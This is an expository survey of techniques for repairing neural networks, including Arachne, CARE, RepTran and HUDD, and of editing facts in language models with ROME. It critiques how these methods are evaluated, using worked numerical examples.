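Some methods try to give gradient descent a better starting point. Zhang and Chan (2019), in *Apricot*, use networks trained on parts of the data to decide which way to move the weights. The procedure, which Zhang and Chan (2021), in *Plum*, set out in more detail, has four steps:

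1. Take several copies of an early version of the faulty network. Train each on a random subset of the training data, then briefly on all of it.
2. For a training image that the faulty network gets wrong, separate the submodels that get it right from those that get it wrong. For each layer, compute the mean weights A of the first group and B of the second.
3. Replace the layer's weights L with L + αA, L − βB or L + αA − βB, where α and β are small numbers.
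4. Train the adjusted network on the full training data for a few passes, then move to the next failure.

When α and β are both 0.1, the third formula changes a weight of 0.50 to 0.514 if the weight's mean is 0.62 in the successful submodels and 0.48 in the others.

Apricot raised the accuracy of five image classifiers by 0.35% to 2.81%, averaging 1.45%, and it needs no new data. But the update does not ensure that the network will correctly classify the image that prompted it. A network with averaged weights may not behave like the networks whose weights were averaged, and the training in step 4 can undo the adjustment. Zhang and Chan acknowledge that a repair can create new failures and that none of the three formulas was best in every case.

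Plum therefore tries all of the formulas, plus a new one, and ranks them. It improved test accuracy by 1.70% to 3.94% on CIFAR-10. However, it uses test accuracy in the ranking and then returns the candidate with the highest test accuracy under the winning formula, so its gains on new data may be smaller.

### Training data that resembles the failures

A network retrained on only a handful of errors can learn to classify those images correctly without learning to handle fog or blur in general. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the errors to generate more training data through style transfer, which redraws one picture in the look of another while keeping its content. If the network misclassified a foggy picture, for example, the tool can redraw a clear training picture of a dog in similar fog. The new picture keeps the label "dog", so nobody has to label it.

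DeepRepair first groups the collected failures into five clusters and favours examples near the centre of each. It then makes two altered versions of every training image by mixing style transfer with ordinary changes such as rotation. The loss combines the usual loss on the original image with a measure of how much the network's predictions on the three versions disagree. Training stops when the loss on validation data has not improved for ten passes.

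They tested this on three networks and 15 kinds of corruption, using 1,000 failures to guide each repair. The repaired networks got between 34.9% and 80.4% of the remaining failures right, depending on the network and the corruption. The original networks scored zero on these images because the images were chosen from their failures. Accuracy on clean images rose for two of the three networks and did not fall for the third.

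DeepRepair's improvements may not come entirely from imitating the failures. AugMix, a general method for altering training images that does not imitate them, did better than DeepRepair on at least eight of the 15 corruptions for the strongest network.

FSGMix has a similar aim but uses the failures differently. According to You and colleagues, it estimates the distribution of faulty inputs from a few failures and uses the estimate to set the parameters of ordinary image alterations. It then makes two altered copies of each training image and fine-tunes the network on the enlarged set. When Yu and colleagues compared it with their own method, FSGMix corrected only 6% to 19% of unseen failures, though a test run by the developers of a competing method is not the best evidence of how well it can work.

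Both tools are meant to produce repairs that carry over to similar errors, but this depends on whether the generated images resemble those the network will process in use. Both are also among the methods that You and colleagues criticise for misusing test data. DeepRepair's 1,000 guiding failures came from corrupted copies of the test images. Each test image had five copies, corrupted with differing severity, so one copy could guide the repair while another was used to measure its success.

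Retraining on generated data can also leave weaknesses that an attacker can find. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* notes that networks retrained on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) usually become more robust, but often fail against new attacks designed for the retrained networks.

### Sorting failures by cause

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, select real or simulated images instead of generating them from failures. Their tool, HUDD, first tries to find why the network fails. For each misclassified test image, it starts from the score of the chosen class and works backwards through the layers, dividing each neuron's share of responsibility among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. The shares for one layer form a heatmap.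 For each layer, HUDD measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps and repeatedly merges the closest images into clusters. It then keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

An engineer can then look at a few images per cluster. For a network that tracks where a driver is looking, HUDD sorted 5,371 failures into 16 clusters, so five images from each made up 1.5% of the failures. In some clusters, the eyelid hid most of the pupil. In others, the gaze direction was almost exactly on the border between two classes. One cluster showed eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no class. Retraining on the existing labels could not correct those errors, and knowing this is useful whether or not the retraining works.

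To retrain the network, HUDD picks new images whose heatmaps lie close to the clusters, and engineers label them if necessary. HUDD then duplicates images from smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, adds the resulting images to the original training data, and continues training from the current weights.

HUDD raised accuracy on all six networks tested, by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points. The largest gains were on two networks that started at about 45% accuracy. But HUDD's advantage over the better of two simpler ways of choosing new images was only 0.30 to 2.08 points, so most of the improvement came from having more data. On the gaze network, the two simpler methods lowered accuracy by 0.18 and 0.15 points. Even the smaller drop means about 200 more errors among the 132,630 test images.

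HUDD clusters images by how the network responded to them, which suggests a shared cause but does not prove one. Failures in the test set also guided the selection of new images, so the test was not fully independent. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), which uses HUDD as a baseline, notes that comparing heatmaps can require a lot of computation for layers with thousands of neurons.

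### Preparing a network for later edits

Editable training, the method that Sinitsin and colleagues propose, makes a network easier to fix before anyone has found the errors. During training, the algorithm repeatedly rehearses an edit. It picks an image and a target label, takes up to ten gradient steps towards that label, and checks the result. The training loss is

L_base + c_edit L_edit + c_loc L_loc.

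L_base is the ordinary loss. L_edit is zero if the edit succeeded within the allowed steps, and otherwise measures how far it fell short. L_loc measures how much the edit changed the network's predictions on other training images. Each gradient step is a function of the original weights, so the algorithm can differentiate through the whole edit and find weights from which later edits do little harm.

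On CIFAR-10, this roughly halved the damage from an edit, from 1.77 to 0.86 points, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. Training took about 2.5 times as long. A larger c_loc reduced the damage further, to 0.65 points, but raised the network's ordinary error rate from 6.3% to 7.2%.

They also corrected 1,000 photographs from the set of naturally difficult images that Sotoudeh and Thakur later used for SqueezeNet. In a standard pre-trained network, one correction lowered accuracy by an average of 4.54 points. Training the network further to imitate its own earlier predictions, without rehearsing edits, reduced the drop to 1.62 points. The best version of editable training reduced it to 0.15 points, which is impressive for a heuristic method. That is still a net loss of about 73 of the 50,000 test images, and the number of newly misclassified images may be higher because newly correct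 ones offset them.

The method also requires the owner of a normally trained network to train it further, using the original data, before making any edit. Sotoudeh and Thakur observe that without those data, the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning.

### Patch networks with an error predictor

Forgetting does not occur if the old weights never change. Kauschke and Lehmann (2018) keep them fixed in *Towards Neural Network Patching* and train two small networks beside the old one. An error predictor estimates whether the old network will misclassify an input. If it predicts an error, a patch network gives the answer instead, taking its input from one of the old network's inner layers.

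This design has an appealing locality, since every input that the predictor does not divert gets exactly the old answer. But the predictor is a trained network and makes mistakes. The design breaks a correct answer when the predictor diverts an input needlessly and the patch then gets it wrong. Suppose the old network gets 9,500 of 10,000 inputs right. If the predictor needlessly diverts 4% of those, and the patch gets a tenth of the diverted ones wrong, the design breaks 38 correct answers. If the predictor also catches 70% of the 500 errors, and the patch gets 80% of those right, the design fixes 280 errors. These results are good, but they depend on the error rates of the predictor and the patch, which only tests can estimate and which can change when the inputs do.

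Kauschke and Lehmann tested the design on streams of handwritten characters that changed partway through, for instance when the characters were turned upside down or new classes appeared. They compared several variants on ten streams with each of three types of network. In two of the three types, a patch that answered every input itself, with no error predictor, most often had the highest average accuracy. Retraining the whole old network often gave the best final accuracy. Error predictors were more useful in convolutional networks, whose inner layers provided better features, but in the other networks the harm from their wrong predictions often outweighed their benefit.

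The streams tested adaptation to a changed world, in which most old answers might no longer be right, so they were a harsh test for the predictor, which is meant to preserve old answers. But without the predictor, the patch answers every input, so old behaviour is no longer protected.

### Early stopping, penalties and replay

A defender of further training could argue that these failures come from careless use, and that competent engineers stop training before the damage spreads, penalise large changes to the weights, and mix old data with the new. Measurements show that each of these precautions helps.

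Sotoudeh and Thakur tested a modified fine-tuning that changed only one layer, penalised the size of the change, and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the repair set. On the foggy digits, drawdown never exceeded 1.9 points, even at the learning rate that had previously produced very poor results. But the repaired networks got only 56% to 71% of the repair points right, and accuracy in fog rose by at most 17.9 points. With 100 lines and the lower learning rate, the modified repair of layer 2 left clean accuracy 2.8 points higher than plain fine-tuning did, but accuracy in fog 47 points lower. On SqueezeNet's difficult photographs, it had almost no effect, good or bad. With the full repair set of 752 images, accuracy on those images went from 18.6% to 19.4% under one setting and to 18.2% under the other.

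This test of the reply is inconclusive because the modified method made several changes at once, and nobody can tell which of them held it back. Sinitsin and colleagues separately tested a penalty called elastic weight consolidation, which adds up the squared changes to the weights, counting a change more heavily if the weight mattered more for earlier learning. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the average damage per edit from 1.77 to 1.24 points, but the share of edits that succeeded fell from 100% to 98.1%. Many users would accept that trade-off, though the penalty still restricts the network's weights rather than its answers.

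Replay, also called rehearsal, returns old examples to the training data. DeepRepair and HUDD both do this, which probably explains much of why their overall accuracy holds up. The foggy lines also contained some replay, because points near the clean end of a line are nearly clean digits. This may be one reason fine-tuning at the lower rate lost less clean accuracy with 100 lines than with 10. With replay, the average loss includes old examples, so breaking many of them adds a lot to it. The average can still fall when a few break, if enough other examples improve.

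After any of these repairs, engineers can run the new network on every input in the repair set and the preservation set. This check is conclusive for those inputs, so fine-tuning that continues until the network corrects every error in the repair set achieves full efficacy if it stops. For other inputs, engineers can only estimate performance statistically, and a held-out set used to decide when to stop training is no longer a fresh sample for that estimate.

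## Repair by finding and adjusting suspect weights

Some repair methods change only the few weights that seem to contribute most to a network's errors, whereas further training can change every weight. Most of these methods work in two stages. The first, fault localisation, ranks neurons or weights by how much they seem to cause the errors. The second searches for new values for the top-ranked ones.

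The method comes from tools that repair ordinary programs. Such a tool looks for lines of code that matter more to failing tests than to passing ones, then tries edits to those lines until the tests pass. The version for networks looks for weights that matter more to known errors than to correct answers, then adjusts them using random search, gradient descent or a constraint solver.

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) describes the tool that later methods most often use as their baseline. Sohn and colleagues built it for cases where one mistake matters much more than others. For instance, reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit is more dangerous than misreading a parking sign. The network's owner may want to fix that confusion quickly, without collecting new data, even if accuracy falls a little elsewhere. In the first version of the paper, they present such a patch as a stopgap until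 someone can retrain the network properly.

### How Arachne chooses weights

Arachne computes two numbers for each weight wᵢⱼ, which connects neuron i in one layer to neuron j in the next:

gradient loss = |∂L/∂wᵢⱼ|

forward impact = (oᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) × ∂O/∂oⱼ

The gradient loss is the size of the derivative that gradient descent uses. In the forward impact, oᵢ is the average output of neuron i, so the fraction is this weight's share of the sum that enters neuron j. ∂O/∂oⱼ measures neuron j's effect on the network's final output O. Suppose neuron j receives 2 × 0.5 = 1 through one weight and 1 × 3 = 3 through another. The weights' shares are 0.25 and 0.75. If ∂O/∂oⱼ is 0.8, their forward impacts are 0.2 and 0.6.

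Arachne computes both numbers on the errors and again on an equally large random sample of correct inputs. It then divides the value for the errors by one plus the value for the correct inputs, so a weight ranks highly if it matters for the errors but not much for the correct answers.

The tool keeps the Pareto front, which contains every weight that no other weight outscores on both gradient loss and forward impact. If four weights score (5, 1), (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 4), the tool drops the one with (2, 2), because (3, 3) is higher on both measures, and keeps the other three. The user doesn't have to decide how to trade gradient loss against forward impact, but also can't choose how many weights the tool keeps. On three small image classifiers, the front contained between 8 and 14 weights on average.

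To test the ranking, Sohn and colleagues added random noise to a single weight until at least 0.1% of the test answers changed, then checked where that weight ranked. On average, it ranked above at least 99.4% of the other weights in all three networks. Ranking by gradient loss alone did almost as well in two of them but reached only 92.4% in the third, which classified pictures of clothes. That network has about 79,000 weights, so even with the full method the damaged weight ranked roughly 440th on average, while Arachne changes about eight weights. Real errors are harder to localise because many weights produce them jointly, as Sohn and colleagues acknowledge, and the ranking can't be checked against a weight already known to be at fault.

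### The search and its score

Arachne looks for new values with differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly combines candidate solutions:

1. Create 100 candidates. Each is a full set of new values for the chosen weights, drawn at random from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the weights in the same layer.
2. For each candidate X, pick three others at random and compute X₁ + F(X₂ − X₃), where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. Make a rival to X by taking each value from this combination with probability 0.7 and from X otherwise.
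3. Put the rival's values into the network and compute its score. If the score is at least as high as X's, the rival replaces X.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, but stop if the best candidate has not changed for ten.

If a weight's values in the three other candidates are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10, and F = 0.5, the combination gives 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.50. The first version of Arachne instead used particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move through the space of possible values, each drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point any of them has found. Neither method needs derivatives, so the score can depend directly on whether an answer is right.

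An input scores 1 if the network classifies it correctly and 1/(1 + loss) if not. The search maximises

fitness = (sum of scores over previously correct inputs) + α × (sum of scores over the errors),

where α is normally 10. The first sum is the only thing that protects the network's old behaviour during the search, and the second sum can outweigh it. Suppose a candidate corrects an error whose loss was 1. That input's score rises from 0.5 to 1, which adds 5 to the fitness. Breaking a correct answer so that its loss becomes 1 subtracts only 0.5. The search will therefore prefer a candidate that fixes this one error and breaks nine such answers to a candidate that changes nothing. A hard constraint would reject every candidate that broke a listed answer.

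Every correct answer scores 1, however small its margin. Sohn and colleagues designed the score this way so that the search would not waste effort making correct answers more confident. As a side effect, a candidate can push many correct answers close to an error without penalty.

The score also depends on which correct inputs it includes. The first version used 200 correctly classified training images, too few to reliably detect when a repair breaks a small share of inputs. In one experiment, Sohn and colleagues took a fully trained classifier of small photographs and tried to repair 20 errors one after another, each time starting from the latest repaired network. Fifteen attempts succeeded, and none of these broke any of the sampled images, but accuracy fell from 100% to 98.9% on the full training set and from 72.3% to 70.0% on held-out images. Each successful repair broke, on average,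 fewer than one training image in a thousand, so 200 random images would usually include none of those. The later version uses all the correct answers in half of the test set, a much larger sample that can still miss newly broken inputs.

### What Arachne fixed and broke

Sohn and colleagues first used Arachne to repair a random tenth of each network's test errors. It corrected 10.8% of them on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 8.7% on the clothing images and 13.0% on the German traffic signs. The paper's text gives the break rate on CIFAR-10 as 0.3%, but its results table gives 3.1%, and only the higher figure fits the reported net loss of about 14 correct answers. The average repair on CIFAR-10 fixed about 200 of the network's 2,751 errors, including some outside the repair set, and broke about 225 of its 7,249 correct answers.

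Arachne did much better on errors of a single type. On CIFAR-10, the most common confusion was a cat classified as a dog. The search used half of the test images, and the repair removed 71% of these errors in the other half. At the same setting of α, accuracy on cats rose by 40 points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With roughly 500 images of each animal, that is about 200 more cats classified correctly and 185 more dogs misclassified. The repair seems mostly to have moved the boundary between the two classes. This fits the view in the first version of the paper that a patch shifts the network's priorities and teaches it nothing new. Lowering α to 1 reduced the gain on cats to 5.7 points and the loss on dogs to 3.8. When the repair targeted shirts classified as T-shirts, accuracy rose by 18.8 points on shirts but fell by 24.4 on T-shirts.

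A search of this kind can also fail to reduce the error it targets. One of the ten most common confusions among traffic signs became slightly more frequent after the repair meant to fix it, even on the images that had guided the search.

A fairness test shows why a repair's gains and losses need separate counts. A classifier that guessed a person's gender from a photograph made errors on 13.2% of women and 2.7% of men. After repair, the rates were 11.5% and 5.6%. The gap narrowed more because the network got worse on men than because it got better on women. In 1,000 photographs with the full dataset's share of women, 22%, there would be about 4 fewer errors on women and 22 more on men. Sohn and colleagues argue that rebalancing may be worth a loss of overall accuracy. Sometimes it may be, but an owner should know that the repair made this tradeoff.

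Further training is more disruptive, at least in Sohn and colleagues' comparison on a deliberately under-trained CIFAR-10 network. Using five examples of the cat-and-dog error and 200 correct images, Arachne fixed 106 of the 10,000 test answers on average and broke 98. Training on the same inputs fixed 549 and broke 452. The retrained network was more accurate overall, but an engineer checking every regression would have more than four times as many to examine.

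The later comparison with Apricot, a tool that moves a network's weights towards those of successful submodels, shows a similar pattern. Across 15 tests, each pairing a network with a common confusion, Arachne removed 61.3% of the targeted errors on unseen images and Apricot removed 10.2%. Arachne took between 2 and 23 minutes, while Apricot took between 1.5 and nearly 10 hours. Sohn and colleagues had shortened Apricot's training and used it to fix single confusions, which it was not designed to do. On one network, Apricot raised test accuracy from 76.4% to about 78%, while Arachne lowered it to about 74.5%.

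### Other ways to choose the weights

CARE, a tool that Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, describe, ranks whole neurons by experiment. It holds a neuron's output at a fixed value β, runs the network on sampled inputs, and averages a measure y of the unwanted behaviour:

causal effect = E[y | do(x = β)]

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the neuron's output x instead of observing it. Sun and colleagues overstate the contrast with gradients when they argue that this measures cause, whereas gradients reflect only statistical correlation. A gradient is also the effect of an intervention, though a tiny one. But a large intervention can reveal effects that a tiny one misses, for example when a neuron is far from the point where it switches on or off.

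CARE then selects the top 10% of neurons and adjusts their weights with particle swarm optimisation to minimise

(1 − α) × unwanted behaviour + α × (1 − accuracy).

In one example, a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year gave men and women favourable predictions at rates that differed by 1.3 percentage points. CARE adjusted 13 neurons and reduced the difference to 0.7 points. Accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. Like Arachne, CARE protects the old behaviour only through a term in the score.

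The choice of neurons clearly mattered in some of the tests. Sun and colleagues gave three image classifiers a backdoor, which makes a network output the attacker's chosen label whenever a small mark appears in the picture. CARE cut the attack's success rate from over 98% to at most about 1%, while the same search on equally many random neurons cut it by only 6.4% on average. They measured success with a mark reconstructed from the network, so these figures do not directly measure the effect of the attacker's original mark. On fairness, adjusting random neurons often gave a larger improvement than CARE did, but with a large loss of accuracy. The worst loss was 19 points, on a credit-scoring network where CARE lost none.

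Sun and colleagues also repaired three aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each of which violated a safety property. They drew 10,000 violating inputs per network. After repair, 65 still violated the property in one network, one did in another, and none did in the third. They also tested 10,000 previously correct inputs per network and found no violations. They count a network as free of violations if its violation rate is below a chosen threshold, so a successful repair may still leave unsafe inputs. The zero counts come from samples, so they don't prove that a network has no violations.

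NeuRecover uses the network's training history to avoid regressions. Tokui and colleagues assume that an error is easier to correct if the network once got that input right. Their tool compares the weights before and after the last pass through the training data. Inputs that went from right to wrong are "regressed", and inputs that went from wrong to right are "improved". NeuRecover then selects

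(B_reg ∩ F_reg) ∩ W_diff \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp).

B_reg and F_reg are the weights with the highest gradient loss and the highest forward impact, respectively, on regressed inputs. B_imp and F_imp are the corresponding sets for improved inputs, and W_diff contains the weights that changed most. The tool selects weights that changed a lot and matter for what the network forgot, and excludes those that matter for what it had just learned.

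Tokui and colleagues report that NeuRecover often caused less than a quarter as many regressions as Arachne, and in some cases a tenth. When fixing one specific type of failure, it broke fewer than 2% of correct answers. They compared it with the first version of Arachne, which ranked weights only by their effect on errors. The later version also uses correct inputs in the ranking, which addresses part of the same problem. NeuRecover needs a saved copy of the earlier weights, which the owner of a downloaded network may not have.

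SHARPEN, a tool from 2026, bases its ranking on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide credit among players who act together. A neuron's Shapley value is its average contribution to the error over all the orders in which the neurons could be added. Suppose an error occurs whenever neuron A or neuron B is active, and both are. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, because the other still causes the error, so a test of one neuron at a time would miss both. In the Shapley calculation, whichever neuron is added first gets full credit and the other gets none, so each averages one half. Computing exact values for n neurons requires evaluating up to 2ⁿ combinations, so the values have to be approximated for networks of realistic size.

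I-REPAIR differs mainly in the second stage, where it makes gradient-based changes to a limited set of weights. It needs only a small set of inputs, not the original training data. Limiting the weights reduces the computation in each step and keeps most of the network fixed, but the loss is still a sum over examples, so it has the same weaknesses as in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Where solvers and verifiers come in

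Some tools use formal methods either to find the suspect weights or to adjust them. The formal step gives an exact result, but that result may be about something other than the finished network.

NNrepair uses a constraint solver in the second stage. It changes a single layer, either the output layer or an inner one. There is no specification of what the neurons in an inner layer should do, so NNrepair infers rules from inputs that the network classifies correctly. A rule might be that when neurons 3 and 7 are on and neuron 12 is off, the answer is "stop sign". NNrepair then treats the weight changes as variables and uses the solver to find values that make the network follow the rule on the failing inputs.

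The solver's new weights satisfy its constraints exactly, but the rule is a pattern in sampled data, so an input can follow it and still get the wrong label. The constraints also cover only the inputs used to build them, so they do not establish how the new weights behave on other inputs. Sun and colleagues, who developed the competing tool CARE, tested both tools on two image classifiers with backdoors. NNrepair reduced the attack's success by only 19.3% and lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, compared with 99.9% and 1.5 points for CARE. They suggest that NNrepair did badly because the fault may lie in several layers at once.

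VeRe, by contrast, uses a verification technique called linear relaxation to rank neurons in the first stage. Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. For example, if the sum z entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the output is never above 0.75(z + 1) and never below 0. Combining these bounds through the layers gives limits on the network's outputs for every input in a region. VeRe uses this calculation to estimate how much changing each neuron could help remove the violation.

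However, these bounds describe the network before the repair. VeRe uses them to choose neurons and then optimises those neurons' weights, so the bounds do not prove that the repaired network meets the specification. An engineer could seek that proof by running a complete verifier on the repaired network, but VeRe does not guarantee that the check will succeed.

### RepTran and vision transformers

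*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) extends Arachne's approach to transformers, the type of network used in most current language models and many image classifiers. A transformer consists of repeated blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the input, and a feed-forward part, which has two ordinary layers. The method changes weights only in the feed-forward part of the last block.

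RepTran scores each hidden neuron in that part of the network by multiplying two measures: the neuron's average output on misclassified inputs, and the difference between correctly classified and misclassified inputs in how much its output varies, alone and together with other neurons. It then multiplies this score separately by each attached weight's gradient loss and forward impact, rescales the two results, and averages them to rank the weights. It selects the 472 highest-ranked weights, about 0.01% of the total in that part, and uses differential evolution to find their new values.

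Ishimoto and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer with 12 blocks, trained on two image datasets, CIFAR-100 with 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet with 200. They chose nine groups of errors for each dataset, for 18 benchmarks in total. Each group contained either the images of one class that the network mistook for another particular class, all the images it wrongly assigned to one class, or all the images of one class that it failed to recognise. The rates below were measured on images not used in the repair and averaged over the 18 benchmarks, with five runs of each.

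| Method | Weights changed | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

RepTran had the highest repair rate on every benchmark and took about eight minutes per repair, against ten for Arachne. Most of its advantage probably comes from changing more weights. When Ishimoto and colleagues modified Arachne to select a fixed number of weights by its two original measures, the tools were nearly equal. On a score that combines the repair rate with the share of correct answers preserved, where 1 is perfect, RepTran with 472 weights reached 0.914 on CIFAR-100 and the modified Arachne 0.908. On Tiny-ImageNet the scores were 0.814 and 0.811. The repair rates differed by a statistically significant amount in only one of eight comparisons, which used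 11 weights. Choosing 472 weights at random did poorly, so localisation is useful, but the new neuron measure adds little to it.

The percentages make the trade-off look better than it is. On the most common confusion between two classes in CIFAR-100, RepTran fixed 20 of the 21 errors in the test set (a 95.2% repair rate) and broke about 80 of some 9,100 correct answers (a 0.9% break rate). In the worst case, on Tiny-ImageNet, it fixed about 12 of 13 targeted errors and broke about 490 of some 8,600 correct answers (5.7%). Few owners would accept 490 new errors for 12 fixes, though Ishimoto and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable because the break rate stayed low.

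These counts leave out any untargeted errors that the new weights corrected by chance. In the CIFAR-100 case, there were about 860 untargeted errors, and total accuracy would stay the same if the repair fixed about 60 of them. In the worst case on Tiny-ImageNet, the repair would have to fix more than a third of the untargeted errors for accuracy to stay the same. The published repair and break rates do not include these chance corrections, so they do not show whether total accuracy rose or fell.

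The score that guides the search may explain much of the breakage. Arachne adds up scores over inputs, but RepTran averages them separately over correct inputs and errors, then multiplies the errors' average by α = 10. For the confusion described above, the repair set had 19 errors and presumably about 9,000 correct answers, so one error counts 10/19 in the score and one correct answer counts 1/9,000. If the losses are similar, fixing one error counts as much as keeping about 4,700 correct answers, and even with α = 1, as much as keeping about 470. This could also be why Ishimoto and colleagues found no significant effect when they varied α between 1 and 10.

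They also compared RepTran with PRoViT, a method for vision transformers that proves its repairs correct on the repair set, and applied every variant to the same part of the network. The figures are average changes relative to RepTran, so +5% in the first column means a repair rate 1.05 times RepTran's.

| PRoViT variant | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | +1% | +22% | +90% |
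| Fine-tuning until the repair set is correct | +10% | +20% | −84% |
| One pass of fine-tuning, then linear program | +5% | −20% | +51% |

Ishimoto and colleagues correctly conclude that no variant beats RepTran on all three measures. The combined variant repaired slightly more answers and broke fewer than RepTran, but took about 50% longer. An owner who can wait a few more minutes would probably prefer it. The pure linear program was less practical because it exceeded its 30-minute limit on five of the nine Tiny-ImageNet benchmarks.

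PRoViT did less damage by average break rate, although a further count appears to favour RepTran. This count covers inputs that only one of the three methods broke in all five runs. Over all benchmarks, the combined PRoViT variant had 525 such inputs, RepTran 137 and the modified Arachne 81. A random search tends to break different inputs in different runs. The count leaves these inputs out, but the average break rate includes them.

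### Choosing the best of many runs

Because these searches are random, engineers can run them repeatedly and keep the best result. A 2025 industry case report shows that heuristic repair can sometimes fix errors without breaking any answer in the test data. The repair it describes came from 660 runs, ten for each of 66 settings, which would take more than three and a half days at RepTran's average speed on a single graphics card.

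Choosing from so many candidates weakens the evidence for the one chosen. Suppose that each of 660 repaired networks breaks 1% of the inputs that the original got right, and that the engineers check each network on 500 such inputs. A single candidate has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.66%, of showing no regressions. If the 660 candidates were independent, about four would pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes would be almost 99%. The engineers would probably find a network that appears regression-free but would break about five of the next 500 such inputs. Real candidates all start from the same network and may break many of the same inputs, which would make the effect smaller.

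A fresh test set solves the problem, because it played no part in choosing the winner. If the chosen network shows no regressions on n fresh inputs, the usual bound of about 3/n on its break rate applies, with 95% confidence. Without fresh data, the bound has to allow for every candidate that might have passed by luck. For 660 candidates, this means solving

660 × (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 9.5/n for large n. With 1,000 inputs, the engineers could claim a break rate below about 0.95%, instead of 0.3% with fresh data. This wider bound holds even if the candidates resemble one another, but only if the test inputs did not also guide the searches that produced them. And if the fresh test does reveal regressions and the engineers go back to pick another candidate, they have used that test set for selection too, and will need a new one.

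## Editing facts and behaviour in language models

A language model has no fixed list of possible answers, so it is hard to specify what a repair should achieve. The model takes a text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adds a token and repeats. For a road-sign classifier, each picture has one correct label, so we can count how many labels a repair corrected. WARP, which repairs text classifiers, also relies on such labels. But there are many correct ways to state where the Space Needle is, and a language model's answer can name the right city and then add something false.

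Changing one fact also has endless consequences. Suppose an engineer edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. (Researchers often test with false facts because the model is unlikely to give the new answer before the edit.) The model should now answer "Paris" however a user asks where the tower is, place the tower in France, and leave it out of a list of sights in Seattle. Its answers about other buildings in Seattle should stay the same. No finite repair set can cover every such case, so researchers test a sample.

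### How researchers score an edit

Most papers on model editing report three scores, under varying names.

| Score | What it measures | Nearest measure for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Success, reliability or efficacy | how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit | efficacy |
| Generality or paraphrase score | how often it gives the new answer to reworded prompts | generalisation |
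| Locality, specificity or neighbourhood score | how often the old answer survives on other prompts | accuracy on a preservation set |

The definitions behind these names differ in strictness. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the most probable output. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one for CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts. If the new answer is "Paris" and the old one is "Seattle", a model that gives them probabilities of 2% and 1% passes this test, even if it would write something else. A model that assigned probabilities at random would pass about half the time.

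The choice of "other prompts" matters just as much. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to insert single facts. Accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On neighbours, which are subjects that share the old answer (such as other Seattle landmarks), the score fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. A preservation set of random facts would have missed nearly all of this damage.

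### ROME: writing one fact into one matrix

To find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, Meng and colleagues gave it 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers contributed most at that position.

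Their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore changes the second matrix W in one of these feed-forward parts. It treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. The input vector k is a key that represents the subject, and the output v = Wk is a value that carries information about the subject. ROME computes the new fact's key k\* by averaging the keys from short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new answer, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.

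The remaining step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that maps k\* to v\* and otherwise fits the old memory as well as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

The columns of K are keys sampled from Wikipedia text, and V holds their values. Meng and colleagues assume that the old W already fits these pairs as well as any matrix can, which means WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. With the constraint, the condition for a minimum becomes ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ, where Λ is a vector of Lagrange multipliers. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

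(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Substituting this into the constraint gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

The same formula gives the side effects. For any other key k, the output of the matrix moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Suppose each key has only two numbers and C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the sampled keys lie mostly along the first direction. If k\* = (1, 1), the key (1, 0) receives about 1% of the change meant for k\*, and the key (0, 1) receives about 99%. ROME shifts the disturbance towards directions that are rare among keys from ordinary text, but some of it nearly always reaches other keys.

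The constraint holds exactly only for the averaged key. A real prompt produces a slightly different key, and later layers still have to turn v\* into the right words, so the algebra does not guarantee that the edit succeeds. In tests on 7,500 CounterFact records, however, ROME had 100% success and a paraphrase score of 96.4%, and the neighbourhood score fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. Each edit works in only one direction, so an engineer who changes the model's output about the Space Needle must make another edit to change which landmark it gives for Seattle.

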